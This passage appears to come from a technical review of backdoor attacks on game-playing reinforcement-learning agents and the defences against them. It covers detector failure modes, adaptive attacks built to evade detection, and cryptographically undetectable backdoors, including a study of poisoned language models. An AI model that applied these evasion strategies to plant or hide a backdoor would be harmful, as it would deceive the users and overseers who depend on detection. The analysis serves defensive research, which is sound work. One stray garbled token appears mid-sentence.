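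PolicyCleanse does no better than guessing against the hard-coded backdoor. Guo and Huang attribute this to the backdoor bypassing the learned weights, which they say defeats optimisation-based methods, but PolicyCleanse's search doesn't use the weights. A more specific explanation is that a trained network also reacts to moves close to the trigger, whereas a hard-coded condition may require an exact match, which leaves the detector no partial successes to learn from. PolicyGuard avoids this problem because it waits for the real trigger instead of searching for one.

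The comparison puts SHINE at a disadvantage because it normally learns from triggered games, which none of the methods could do in this test. However, SHINE had access to each full test game before scoring its steps, and PolicyGuard doesn't need the full game. PolicyGuard was also about 9% faster.

An AUC near 0.86 still allows many false alarms. In another test, using a newer attack on two Atari games, PolicyGuard caught 75% to 80% of triggered steps and wrongly flagged about 10% of ordinary ones. At that rate, a 60-step game without a trigger would produce about six false alarms. Guo and Huang don't give the corresponding rates for the two-player games. Requiring several alarms in a row, as BehaviorGuard does, would reduce false alarms but delay the defender's response.

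The test included only the first four steps after the backdoor activated, and Guo and Huang observed that agents in the two-player games failed only after at least ten malicious steps in a row. A defender could therefore wait for three or four alarms and still have several steps left to act.

PolicyGuard doesn't supply a replacement action. Guo and Huang suggest using SHINE's repair or a safe default action. A car can brake, but a running humanoid has no obvious safe default, and standing still can lose the game. Plan2Cleanse's planner might work better with PolicyGuard, because it can search for a good action from the current position, and PolicyGuard's detections could start the search. This would remove the need to find the trigger in advance, although the planner would still need an accurate simulator.

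### The clean baseline and a new opponent

Both defences judge the agent by its behaviour in games that the defender believes to be clean, so the results depend on the choice of games. BehaviorGuard's results also depend on which agent played them. A user who has only the suspect policy must calibrate the detector on that policy. Any trace that the backdoor leaves in untriggered play then becomes part of the baseline, so the detector can't find it. A clean reference agent would avoid this problem, but its action probabilities could differ from the suspect's simply because it was trained separately.

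PolicyGuard's experiment has a related weakness. The ordinary steps come from publicly released agents and the triggered steps from backdoored ones, so some of the difference in scores could reflect the agents' styles of play. Comparing triggered and untriggered steps from the same backdoored agent would remove this doubt.

A new opponent can make a clean agent's actions look abnormal against the baseline. If the opponent fights from a crouch when every calibration opponent stood upright, the agent has to respond with actions it rarely used before. Suppose this pushes half of its steps above BehaviorGuard's threshold, up from 5%. If the steps were independent, a 60-step game would have about a 60% chance of containing five high scores in a row. The guard would then start replacing good responses to the new opponent with actions that suited the old ones.

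Yu and colleagues acknowledge that new opponents or updated policies may require recalibration. The defender would have to play new games and be sure that the new opponent never performed the trigger in them, because otherwise the agent's failures would enter the baseline as normal play. Ruling out the trigger is easy with an opponent that the defender has trained, but much harder with a stranger's agent, which is the kind most likely to know the trigger.

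A new opponent affects PolicyGuard more directly because PolicyGuard's input includes the agent's view of the opponent. An unfamiliar posture can raise the variance before the agent has acted abnormally. Guo and Huang didn't test new opponents, but they found a similar sensitivity when they added random noise to the observations. Detection dropped noticeably once the noise magnitude exceeded 0.2, and it dropped more in the two-player games than in Atari.

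The trigger is an unusual series of movements by the opponent, so PolicyGuard may partly be detecting those movements and not the agent's response to them. A defender could test this by having the opponent make the same movements against a clean agent. If PolicyGuard raised as many alarms in those games, it would be detecting the opponent's unusual behavior, whether or not the agent had a backdoor.

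## Telling a backdoor from an ordinary weakness

PolicyCleanse and Plan2Cleanse both reward an opponent for making the suspect agent lose. A successful search finds moves that make the agent fail, but it doesn't show whether anybody planted that response, because ordinary training also leaves weaknesses that the search may have found instead.

### Weaknesses in clean agents

Gleave and colleagues looked for such weaknesses in the agents that Bansal and colleagues released, none of which has a known backdoor. They used PPO to train an opponent against each frozen agent for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the agent's own training. In You Shall Not Pass, the blocker they trained won 86% of its games, compared with 47% for a normal blocker. Their blocker never stood up but dropped to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched.

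To find out why, Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker from the runner by replacing the blocker's position in the runner's observations with a typical starting position. The runner then won 99% of its games against the trained blocker. Against a runner with the same change, a normal blocker's win rate rose from 47% to 78%. The trained blocker therefore wins by influencing the runner through its observations, and a BackdooRL trigger reaches its victim the same way. In both cases a humanoid collapses after observing another one move strangely, and the two search methods treat such a fall as the sign of a trigger.

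Policies with memory, such as the LSTM wrestlers in Sumo, have weaknesses too. An opponent that falls loses at once, so the trained opponent learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One wrestler fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Against two other wrestlers, the trained opponents won only 62% and 45% of games, fewer than the best normal opponents did.

Odd behaviour alone doesn't trigger these weaknesses. Opponents that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of games in Sumo and You Shall Not Pass. In Sumo, ants were harder to exploit than humanoids. Gleave and colleagues suggest that an agent becomes more vulnerable as its opponent controls more of the numbers it observes. In Sumo, these were 24 joint positions for a humanoid and 15 for an ant.

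### Why the searches found nothing in clean agents

Guo and colleagues tested PolicyCleanse on 50 clean humanoids in You Shall Not Pass and found no triggers, despite the earlier result with a trained blocker in the same game. This may be because their detector acts for only 10 steps and then stands idle, while the trained blocker can keep adjusting its body for the whole game. An agent that collapses without further interference looks more like one that has switched to a failing policy.

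The idle phase doesn't completely remove the opponent's influence, though. If "idle" means that the detector stops driving its joints, a humanoid detector collapses and stays in view. The trained blocker won from the ground, so a detector could in principle use its 10 steps to fall into a harmful position and stay there.

The search may also have been too short to find an ordinary weakness. If each training iteration covered one 60-step game, 2,500 iterations would come to 150,000 steps, under 1% of the training that Gleave and colleagues gave their opponents. An iteration may have covered several games, but it would take more than 130 per iteration to match that training. PolicyCleanse has an easier task, though, because it only has to beat an agent from one fixed starting position. A fairly simple test would be to let the detector play whole games against the same clean agents, with no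 idle phase. If it learned to beat them, the idle phase would explain the clean result. If it still failed, the search might be too weak to find such flaws.

Guo and colleagues also argue that their pseudo-triggers aren't "natural Trojans". Besides the evidence from clean agents, they point out that most pseudo-triggers lie close to the planted trigger and far from ordinary moves. Distance from ordinary moves is weak evidence, because a blocker writhing on the ground doesn't look like a normal opponent either. Closeness to the planted trigger is much better evidence, at least for humanoids.

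Plan2Cleanse makes a similar argument. Chen and colleagues found no triggers in clean models, and they conclude from their distance measurements that the sequences they found are separate from "benign or adversarial trajectories". But they measured distances only to the movements of clean agents, so no data support the claim about adversarial trajectories. For humanoids, the found sequences were also farther from clean movements (14.8) than the planted trigger was (12.7). The planner thus tends to return moves stranger than the trigger, as one would expect from a search that exploits unfamiliarity. Training opponents against clean agents and measuring how far their moves are from the planted triggers would supply the missing comparison.

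A network's internal activity may not show whether an agent has a backdoor or an ordinary weakness. Gleave and colleagues modelled clean agents' network activity during normal games and found that opponents trained to beat those agents produced the least typical activity. In Sumo, normal opponents missing from the model's training data produced activity about as unusual as a random opponent did. Abnormal activity can therefore come from a backdoor, an ordinary weakness or a new opponent.

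### Differences between the clean and backdoored agents

The clean agents that PolicyCleanse passed differ from the backdoored ones in more ways than the backdoor. The table compares them, along with a kind of agent that Guo and colleagues don't report testing.

| Agent | Network | Training | Search result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, Run to Goal and You Shall Not Pass | Feed-forward | PPO | No triggers |
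| Clean, Sumo | LSTM | PPO | No triggers |
| Clean, cloned | LSTM | Behaviour cloning | Not reported |
| Backdoored, all games | LSTM | Behaviour cloning | Triggers found |

In Run to Goal and You Shall Not Pass, the network, the training method and the backdoor all change at once. Any of them could make an agent easier to knock off balance.

Sumo helps separate these explanations because the clean and backdoored wrestlers are both LSTMs. The clean ones yielded no triggers, while the backdoored ones often lost to moves that merely looked different from a normal opponent's. Memory alone is therefore unlikely to explain the sensitivity. Tests by Gleave and colleagues support this, since the released wrestlers they used are also LSTMs and almost never lost to a random opponent. The remaining explanations are the cloning, the backdoor or a combination of the two.

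There are good reasons to suspect cloning. Chen and colleagues trained each backdoored agent on 2,000 normal games and 500 games with the trigger. Even if every game lasted 500 steps, that would be 1.25 million steps, less than 0.2% of the at least 680 million used to train each released agent. The released agents also trained against many older versions of their opponents and lost reward whenever they stumbled. A cloned agent learns only what the recorded player did in the recorded situations, so it hasn't learned to recover if a strange opponent pushes it into a situation outside the recordings. The overfitting that Guo and colleagues suspect in Sumo would be an example of this.

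But the backdoor could have the same effect. In the training games, the victim is meant to learn to win against normal opponents and to fail after an opponent performs the trigger. A network could fit both by failing whenever an opponent isn't normal. This weakness would come from the attack, even though it would be much broader than the attacker intended.

The ant results are harder to interpret. Random search did about as well as PolicyCleanse on ants, but it had up to 1,000 attempts per seed. If all seeds were equally difficult, only about one random sequence in 1,100 had to work to produce this result. The backdoored ants are therefore far steadier than the backdoored wrestlers, and their "triggers" might be occasional stumbles. Stumbles would have to be nearly 30 times as common as a bell curve of rewards would predict, which is plausible for a four-legged body in a physics simulator.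 The full search found nothing in clean ants, so they presumably stumble less. But Chen and colleagues don't describe how they trained their clean models, and ants trained by reinforcement learning might simply be steadier than cloned ones.

Other evidence suggests that the agents are responding to the trigger itself. When Guo and colleagues added errors to the planted trigger in Run to Goal and You Shall Not Pass, the agents failed less often. An agent that fails against anything unfamiliar should fail at least as often when the moves get stranger, so the agents in these games seem to react to something specific in the trigger. Random search also almost never worked on humanoids in Run to Goal.

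Some of the published detections may therefore reflect fragile cloned policies rather than the planted response. This seems likely for many of the Sumo detections, possible for some of the ant detections, and least likely for those of humanoids in Run to Goal. Neither team draws this conclusion, and their experiments can't confirm it or rule it out.

### The missing control

An LSTM cloned from clean play would help to tell a backdoor from an ordinary weakness. The researchers would use the same winning policy, number of games and training settings as for a backdoored agent, but leave out the games with the trigger, and then run the same search on it. The original BackdooRL experiments don't include such an agent either, since Wang and colleagues took their clean baseline from games between two normal agents.

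A second version would keep the games in which the opponent performs the trigger, but have the recorded victim keep playing well. This clone would see the same oppon的 gestures as the backdoored agent but learn a different response to them. If only the first clone were fragile, the cause would probably be a lack of variety in its training games. If neither clone were fragile, the backdoor would be the most likely cause of the weakness.

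The results would also show how many successful seeds a defender should require before calling an agent infected. In their early draft, Guo and colleagues required the search to succeed on more than a set share of seeds, for example 10%, but their later rule required only one success. If the search worked on 5% of seeds for clean clones, then over 500 independent seeds the 10% rule would almost never flag a clone, while the single-success rule would flag nearly every one. The 10% rule could miss some backdoored agents, however, because the lowest success rate they later reported for backdoored ants was only 11.6%.

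One simpler check for a defender with a single suspect agent is to hide the opponent from that agent, as Gleave and colleagues did. This shows whether the agent fails because of what it sees or because the opponent trips it. The defender needs control over the agent's observations but no access to its weights. The check can't distinguish a backdoor from a weakness like the runner's, since both depend on what the agent sees.

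Replaying the moves that defeat the suspect agent against separately trained clean agents may help tell a backdoor from an ordinary weakness. If the clean agents also lose, the suspect probably shares a common weakness. If only the suspect loses, a backdoor is more likely but not proved, because ordinary weaknesses also vary between agents. The kneeling opponent, for instance, was very effective against one wrestler but mediocre against others.

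### When the difference matters

A user who only wants a reliable agent has little reason to care where a weakness came from. An ordinary weakness isn't much safer than a planted one, because any opponent who can play against the agent often enough can look for it. Gleave and colleagues trained each of their opponents in about eight hours on four processor cores, without access to the victim's weights.

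Ordinary weaknesses can also be hard to remove. When Gleave and colleagues retrained the runner against the blocker that had beaten it, the blocker's win rate fell from 87% to about 10%. They then trained new blockers against the retrained runners, and these won at least as often as the first one had, though they had to change tactics and trip the runner by lying in its way. Retraining also made the runner worse in normal play. Even when it practised against a mixture of normal and adversarial blockers, a normal blocker's win rate against it rose from 48% to 57%. A user who repairs one weakness should therefore search for others and retest normal play, whether or not anybody planted the first one.

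The origin of a weakness matters much more to someone deciding whether a supplier acted maliciously. Suppose 1% of supplied agents have a backdoor, and a search flags 95% of those and 5% of the others. Only about 16% of the flagged agents would have a backdoor. The 5% is invented, and the true rate could be far lower for agents trained by self-play and far higher for cloned ones. A supplier might clone agents for innocent reasons, such as combining several policies into one network, so an investigator would need the false alarm rate for agents made the same way.

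The training games would be better evidence than any search result, because an honest supplier would have no reason to make hundreds of recordings in which a capable player fails after an opponent's gesture.

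## Attackers who know the defence

A supplier who plants a backdoor can also read the papers on how to find one. PolicyCleanse looks for a collapse in reward, BehaviorGuard for a shift in action probabilities, and PolicyGuard for unfamiliar steps. The main two-player results for all three use backdoors from BackdooRL, an earlier attack that wasn't designed to hide these signs. Even perfect results on those backdoors don't show how well a detector would work against an attacker who tested their own agent with it before release. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) warns that without formal definitions and proofs, this kind of research can turn into "cat-and-mouse games" between rival groups.

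### Adaptive attacks and merely new ones

An adaptive attacker designs a backdoor to escape a particular defence, but a defence can also fail against an attack that wasn't designed to escape it. The hard-coded backdoor that PolicyCleanse detected no better than by guessing falls between these two cases. Guo and Huang expected the backdoor to escape defences that search for a trigger, but they don't describe adjusting it to escape PolicyCleanse's detector.

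Q-Inception, a patch attack from 2025, is a clearer example of an attack that is new but not adaptive. PolicyGuard's AUC against it was 0.843 in Pong and 0.864 in Breakout, only slightly lower than the 0.857 and 0.869 it reached against an older patch attack. This is good evidence that PolicyGuard isn't tied to one attack, but weaker evidence of how it would do against an adaptive attacker, who can use any published attack or design another. A defence should therefore do no better against an adaptive attacker than against the attack it has handled worst so far.

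### PolicyCleanse and a backdoor that fails slowly

PolicyCleanse checks whether the suspect agent fails within 50 steps after the detector has made its moves. Guo and colleagues considered an attacker who knows this and makes the triggered agent fail slowly, so that little has gone wrong by the end of those 50 steps. They trained one such agent for each of the four games, and all four escaped detection.

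The slow agents took 14% to 59% longer to fail, depending on the game. A backdoor that normally takes 60 to 70 steps to cause failure would then take about 68 to 80 steps with the smallest delay and 95 to 111 with the largest. PolicyCleanse monitors a humanoid for only 60 steps, so it would stop before these failures.

Slowing the failure also weakened the attack, reducing its effectiveness by more than 19.6% in every game compared with ordinary BackdooRL. In Sumo, You Shall Not Pass and Run to Goal with ants, the triggered agent failed about as rarely as an agent whose opponent never used the trigger. Guo and colleagues think this is probably because the slow-failing policy is less bad at the game to begin with, and because the LSTM may forget the trigger before the failure is complete. They add that a slow failure gives a human supervisor more time to notice and take control. They conclude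 that attackers have little incentive to use BackdooRL or its variants against PolicyCleanse.

This conclusion is reasonable for the attack tested, because a detector that an attacker can evade is still useful if evading it makes the backdoor nearly harmless. But the experiment covers only one strategy and one agent per game, and a real attacker could train many agents and release the most effective one that evades detection. The slow backdoor also kept more of its effect in Run to Goal with humanoids than in the other three games.

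Some attackers don't need a quick or total failure either. Suppose an agent normally wins 50% of its games and the trigger lowers this to 45%. Someone who bet against it at even odds in 1,000 triggered games would gain 100 stakes on average. The owner would struggle to notice the change over 100 games, because chance gives the win rate a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The argument about human supervisors also holds only if somebody is watching and can step in, and a gradual decline may look less suspicious than a sudden fall.

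A defender could respond by waiting longer than 50 steps. The attacker would then have to slow the failure further, presumably making the attack even less effective, but Guo and colleagues didn't test this. Plan2Cleanse uses similar signs to identify triggers, so a slow failure could make them harder for it to detect too. Guo and colleagues list sensitivity to adaptive attacks as a limitation of PolicyCleanse and acknowledge that more advanced attacks may escape it without losing their effect.

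### Attacks that keep rewards looking normal

Yu and colleagues tested BehaviorGuard, BIRD and SHINE on attacks that give a defender less information. They compared the defences by recovery ratio, the share of lost wins or lost game score that a defence restores. A ratio of 1 means the agent plays as well as it does without the trigger.

In the reward-constrained attack, from the same 2025 paper as Q-Inception, the attacker can alter rewards during training only within a limit. In the single-agent sequential attack, a patch moves clockwise through the four corners of the screen over four steps, and the agent misbehaves only afterwards. The team version uses sequences of agents' actions.

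| Defence | Ordinary attacks | Reward-constrained | Sequential, single agent | Sequential, cooperative team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIRD | 0.883 | 0.641 | 0.737 | 0.817 |
| SHINE | 1.074 | 0.722 | 0.875 | 0.840 |
| BehaviorGuard | 1.054 | 1.090 | 0.981 | 0.953 |

BIRD's decline under the reward-constrained attack makes sense, because smaller changes to the training rewards should leave a weaker trace in the value network that guides BIRD's search. SHINE doesn't use the suspect agent's value network, so its decline needs another explanation. Yu and colleagues say these attacks generally make triggers harder to identify.

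The size of the declines is less certain. The ordinary column averages over Atari, competitive and cooperative games, and it includes the BIRD and SHINE figures that match scaled versions of earlier published results. The paper doesn't name the games behind the reward-constrained column. If they were all Atari games, the fair comparison is with ordinary attacks on Atari alone. The published scores for those attacks give ratios of 0.922 for BIRD, 1.250 for SHINE and 1.090 for BehaviorGuard. On that comparison, BIRD and SHINE would have declined by more than the table suggests, and BehaviorGuard's ratio would have stayed the same instead of improving.

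The recovery ratio also requires the trigger to lower the agent's score, since otherwise there is nothing to recover. These experiments therefore don't cover backdoors that do harm while the score stays normal. They also don't include a new attack on a two-player competitive game.

None of these attackers tried to evade BehaviorGuard. An adaptive attacker would try to keep the drift score low, and Yu and colleagues leave that test to future work. They argue that the defence works because a backdoor has to change the agent's action probabilities to be reliable. However, an agent can also lose by taking a common action at the wrong moment, and this might barely raise the drift score because the score doesn't take the situation into account. Only an experiment could show how much damage an attacker can do while keeping the score low.

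### PolicyGuard's adaptive tests

Guo and Huang tried two adaptive attacks on PolicyGuard. They tested the first in Run to Goal with humanoids and You Shall Not Pass. The attacker has the defender's statistical model and uses it to pick malicious actions that score as no more unfamiliar than normal ones. The resulting actions are slightly altered versions of what the agent would do anyway.

The agent didn't learn the backdoor when the trigger was in 20% of the training games, the usual setting, or at any share up to 40%. Above that, the trigger began to work, but the agent played much worse without it, and its triggered steps looked clearly unfamiliar again. This is probably because the network can hardly distinguish the malicious actions from the normal ones in training, so it needs many more examples to learn the difference.

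In the second test, on Breakout, the attacker adjusts the trigger patch to look as familiar as possible to the model. PolicyGuard still reached an AUC of 0.837, compared with 0.869 against the ordinary patch. Guo and Huang suggest that the patch was fitted too closely to the attacker's copy of the model. They also point out that bad actions lead to unusual positions, which the model detects even if the patch looks normal.

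In both tests, the defender refits the model after the attacker has finished, which is realistic because a defender would fit it to the agent they received. But the attacker also has that agent and could refit the model, check the result and adjust the backdoor again. Guo and Huang describe only one round of adjustment, so their evidence doesn't fully support their claim that PolicyGuard "effectively prevents adaptive attacks in practice".

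Junfeng Guo is the first author of both PolicyCleanse and PolicyGuard, so the adaptive tests of the two defences come from closely related teams. People who design a defence know its weak points well but have less reason than outsiders to keep trying until an attack succeeds.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that some backdoors in classifiers can't feasibly be detected, assuming that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any efficient algorithm. A malicious trainer produces a classifier and a secret key. With the key, the trainer can slightly change any input so that the classifier gives a chosen answer. The first construction works for any classifier if the tester has only black-box access. It uses a digital signature scheme, a cryptographic method in which only the holder of a key can produce a valid signature. The backdoor activates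 only when the input contains a valid signature, so a tester without the key can't feasibly find an input on which the original and backdoored classifiers differ. The second construction hides the backdoor even from a tester who has the weights and the training data. The trainer tampers only with the random numbers used in training, and the construction works for two simple kinds of model built on random features.

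The black-box argument roughly extends to policies, since a program could check for a signature before choosing an action. PolicyCleanse and Plan2Cleanse would then have little to guide their searches, because a nearly correct signature has no more effect than a random one. But an opponent in these games can't edit the victim's observations, so it would have to produce the exact input by moving its body. Goldwasser and colleagues prove nothing about that case, and their second construction doesn't cover LSTMs trained by cloning or reinforcement learning.

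The proofs also concern tests made without the key. Once an opponent performs the trigger, a monitor can see the agent's bad actions, so the proofs don't rule out defences such as PolicyGuard.

How the attacker planted the backdoor also matters. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker who can only choose the labels of training examples, meaning the outputs the model should learn to give. This attacker can plant a backdoor only if ordinary training can teach the model the rule that separates triggers from other inputs. A defender with the model's weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker can then run the same training and learn the rule too.

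Kaneko tested this on four language models. When the secret rule depended on one number in a list of 16, the attacker's models followed it with 0.86 to 0.94 accuracy, and the defender's models recovered it with 0.85 to 0.93 accuracy. When the rule depended on all 16 numbers through secret weights, both sides did no better than guessing.

BackdooRL also plants its backdoor through training examples, with the recorded actions as labels, so it probably can't hide a cryptographic trigger rule. The proof doesn't strictly apply, because it assumes independent examples, while each action in a game changes what the agent observes next. The proof also assumes that the defender has labelled examples of the trigger, which someone who has just downloaded a policy doesn't have. SHINE's recordings of lost games are the closest thing to such examples. The main obstacle to defending against this type of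 attack may therefore be obtaining examples of the trigger. Kaneko's result doesn't cover a supplier who edits the weights or the program directly.

### Correcting actions without detecting the backdoor

Since detection can be impossible, Goldwasser and colleagues recommend looking for ways to neutralise a backdoor without finding it. They show that their signature-based backdoors can survive further training, so retraining is not a reliable way to do this. Kaneko points to a later defence, by Goldwasser and others in 2025, that removes backdoors without detecting them.

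The most direct way to defend a policy is to correct its actions. A backdoor in these games causes harm through the agent's actions, so a defender who can recognise a harmful action doesn't need to know why the policy chose it. BehaviorGuard partly works this way, although it still has to detect that an action is unusual. Plan2Cleanse's planner could go further if it checked every action, rather than starting only when the opponent's move resembles a known trigger. At about 2,000 simulated steps per action, this would take about 120,000 simulated steps for a 60-step game.

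An adaptive attacker can still exploit how such a defence assesses harm. The planner looks about four steps ahead, so it could miss an action whose harm appears later, and the slow failures that escaped PolicyCleanse might escape it too. Goldwasser and colleagues describe a similar weakness in their proposal for classifiers, which adds random noise to each input to mask the trigger. Their method works only if the defender knows roughly how much the attacker changes the input, and an attacker who knows the noise level can choose a change that the noise doesn't mask.
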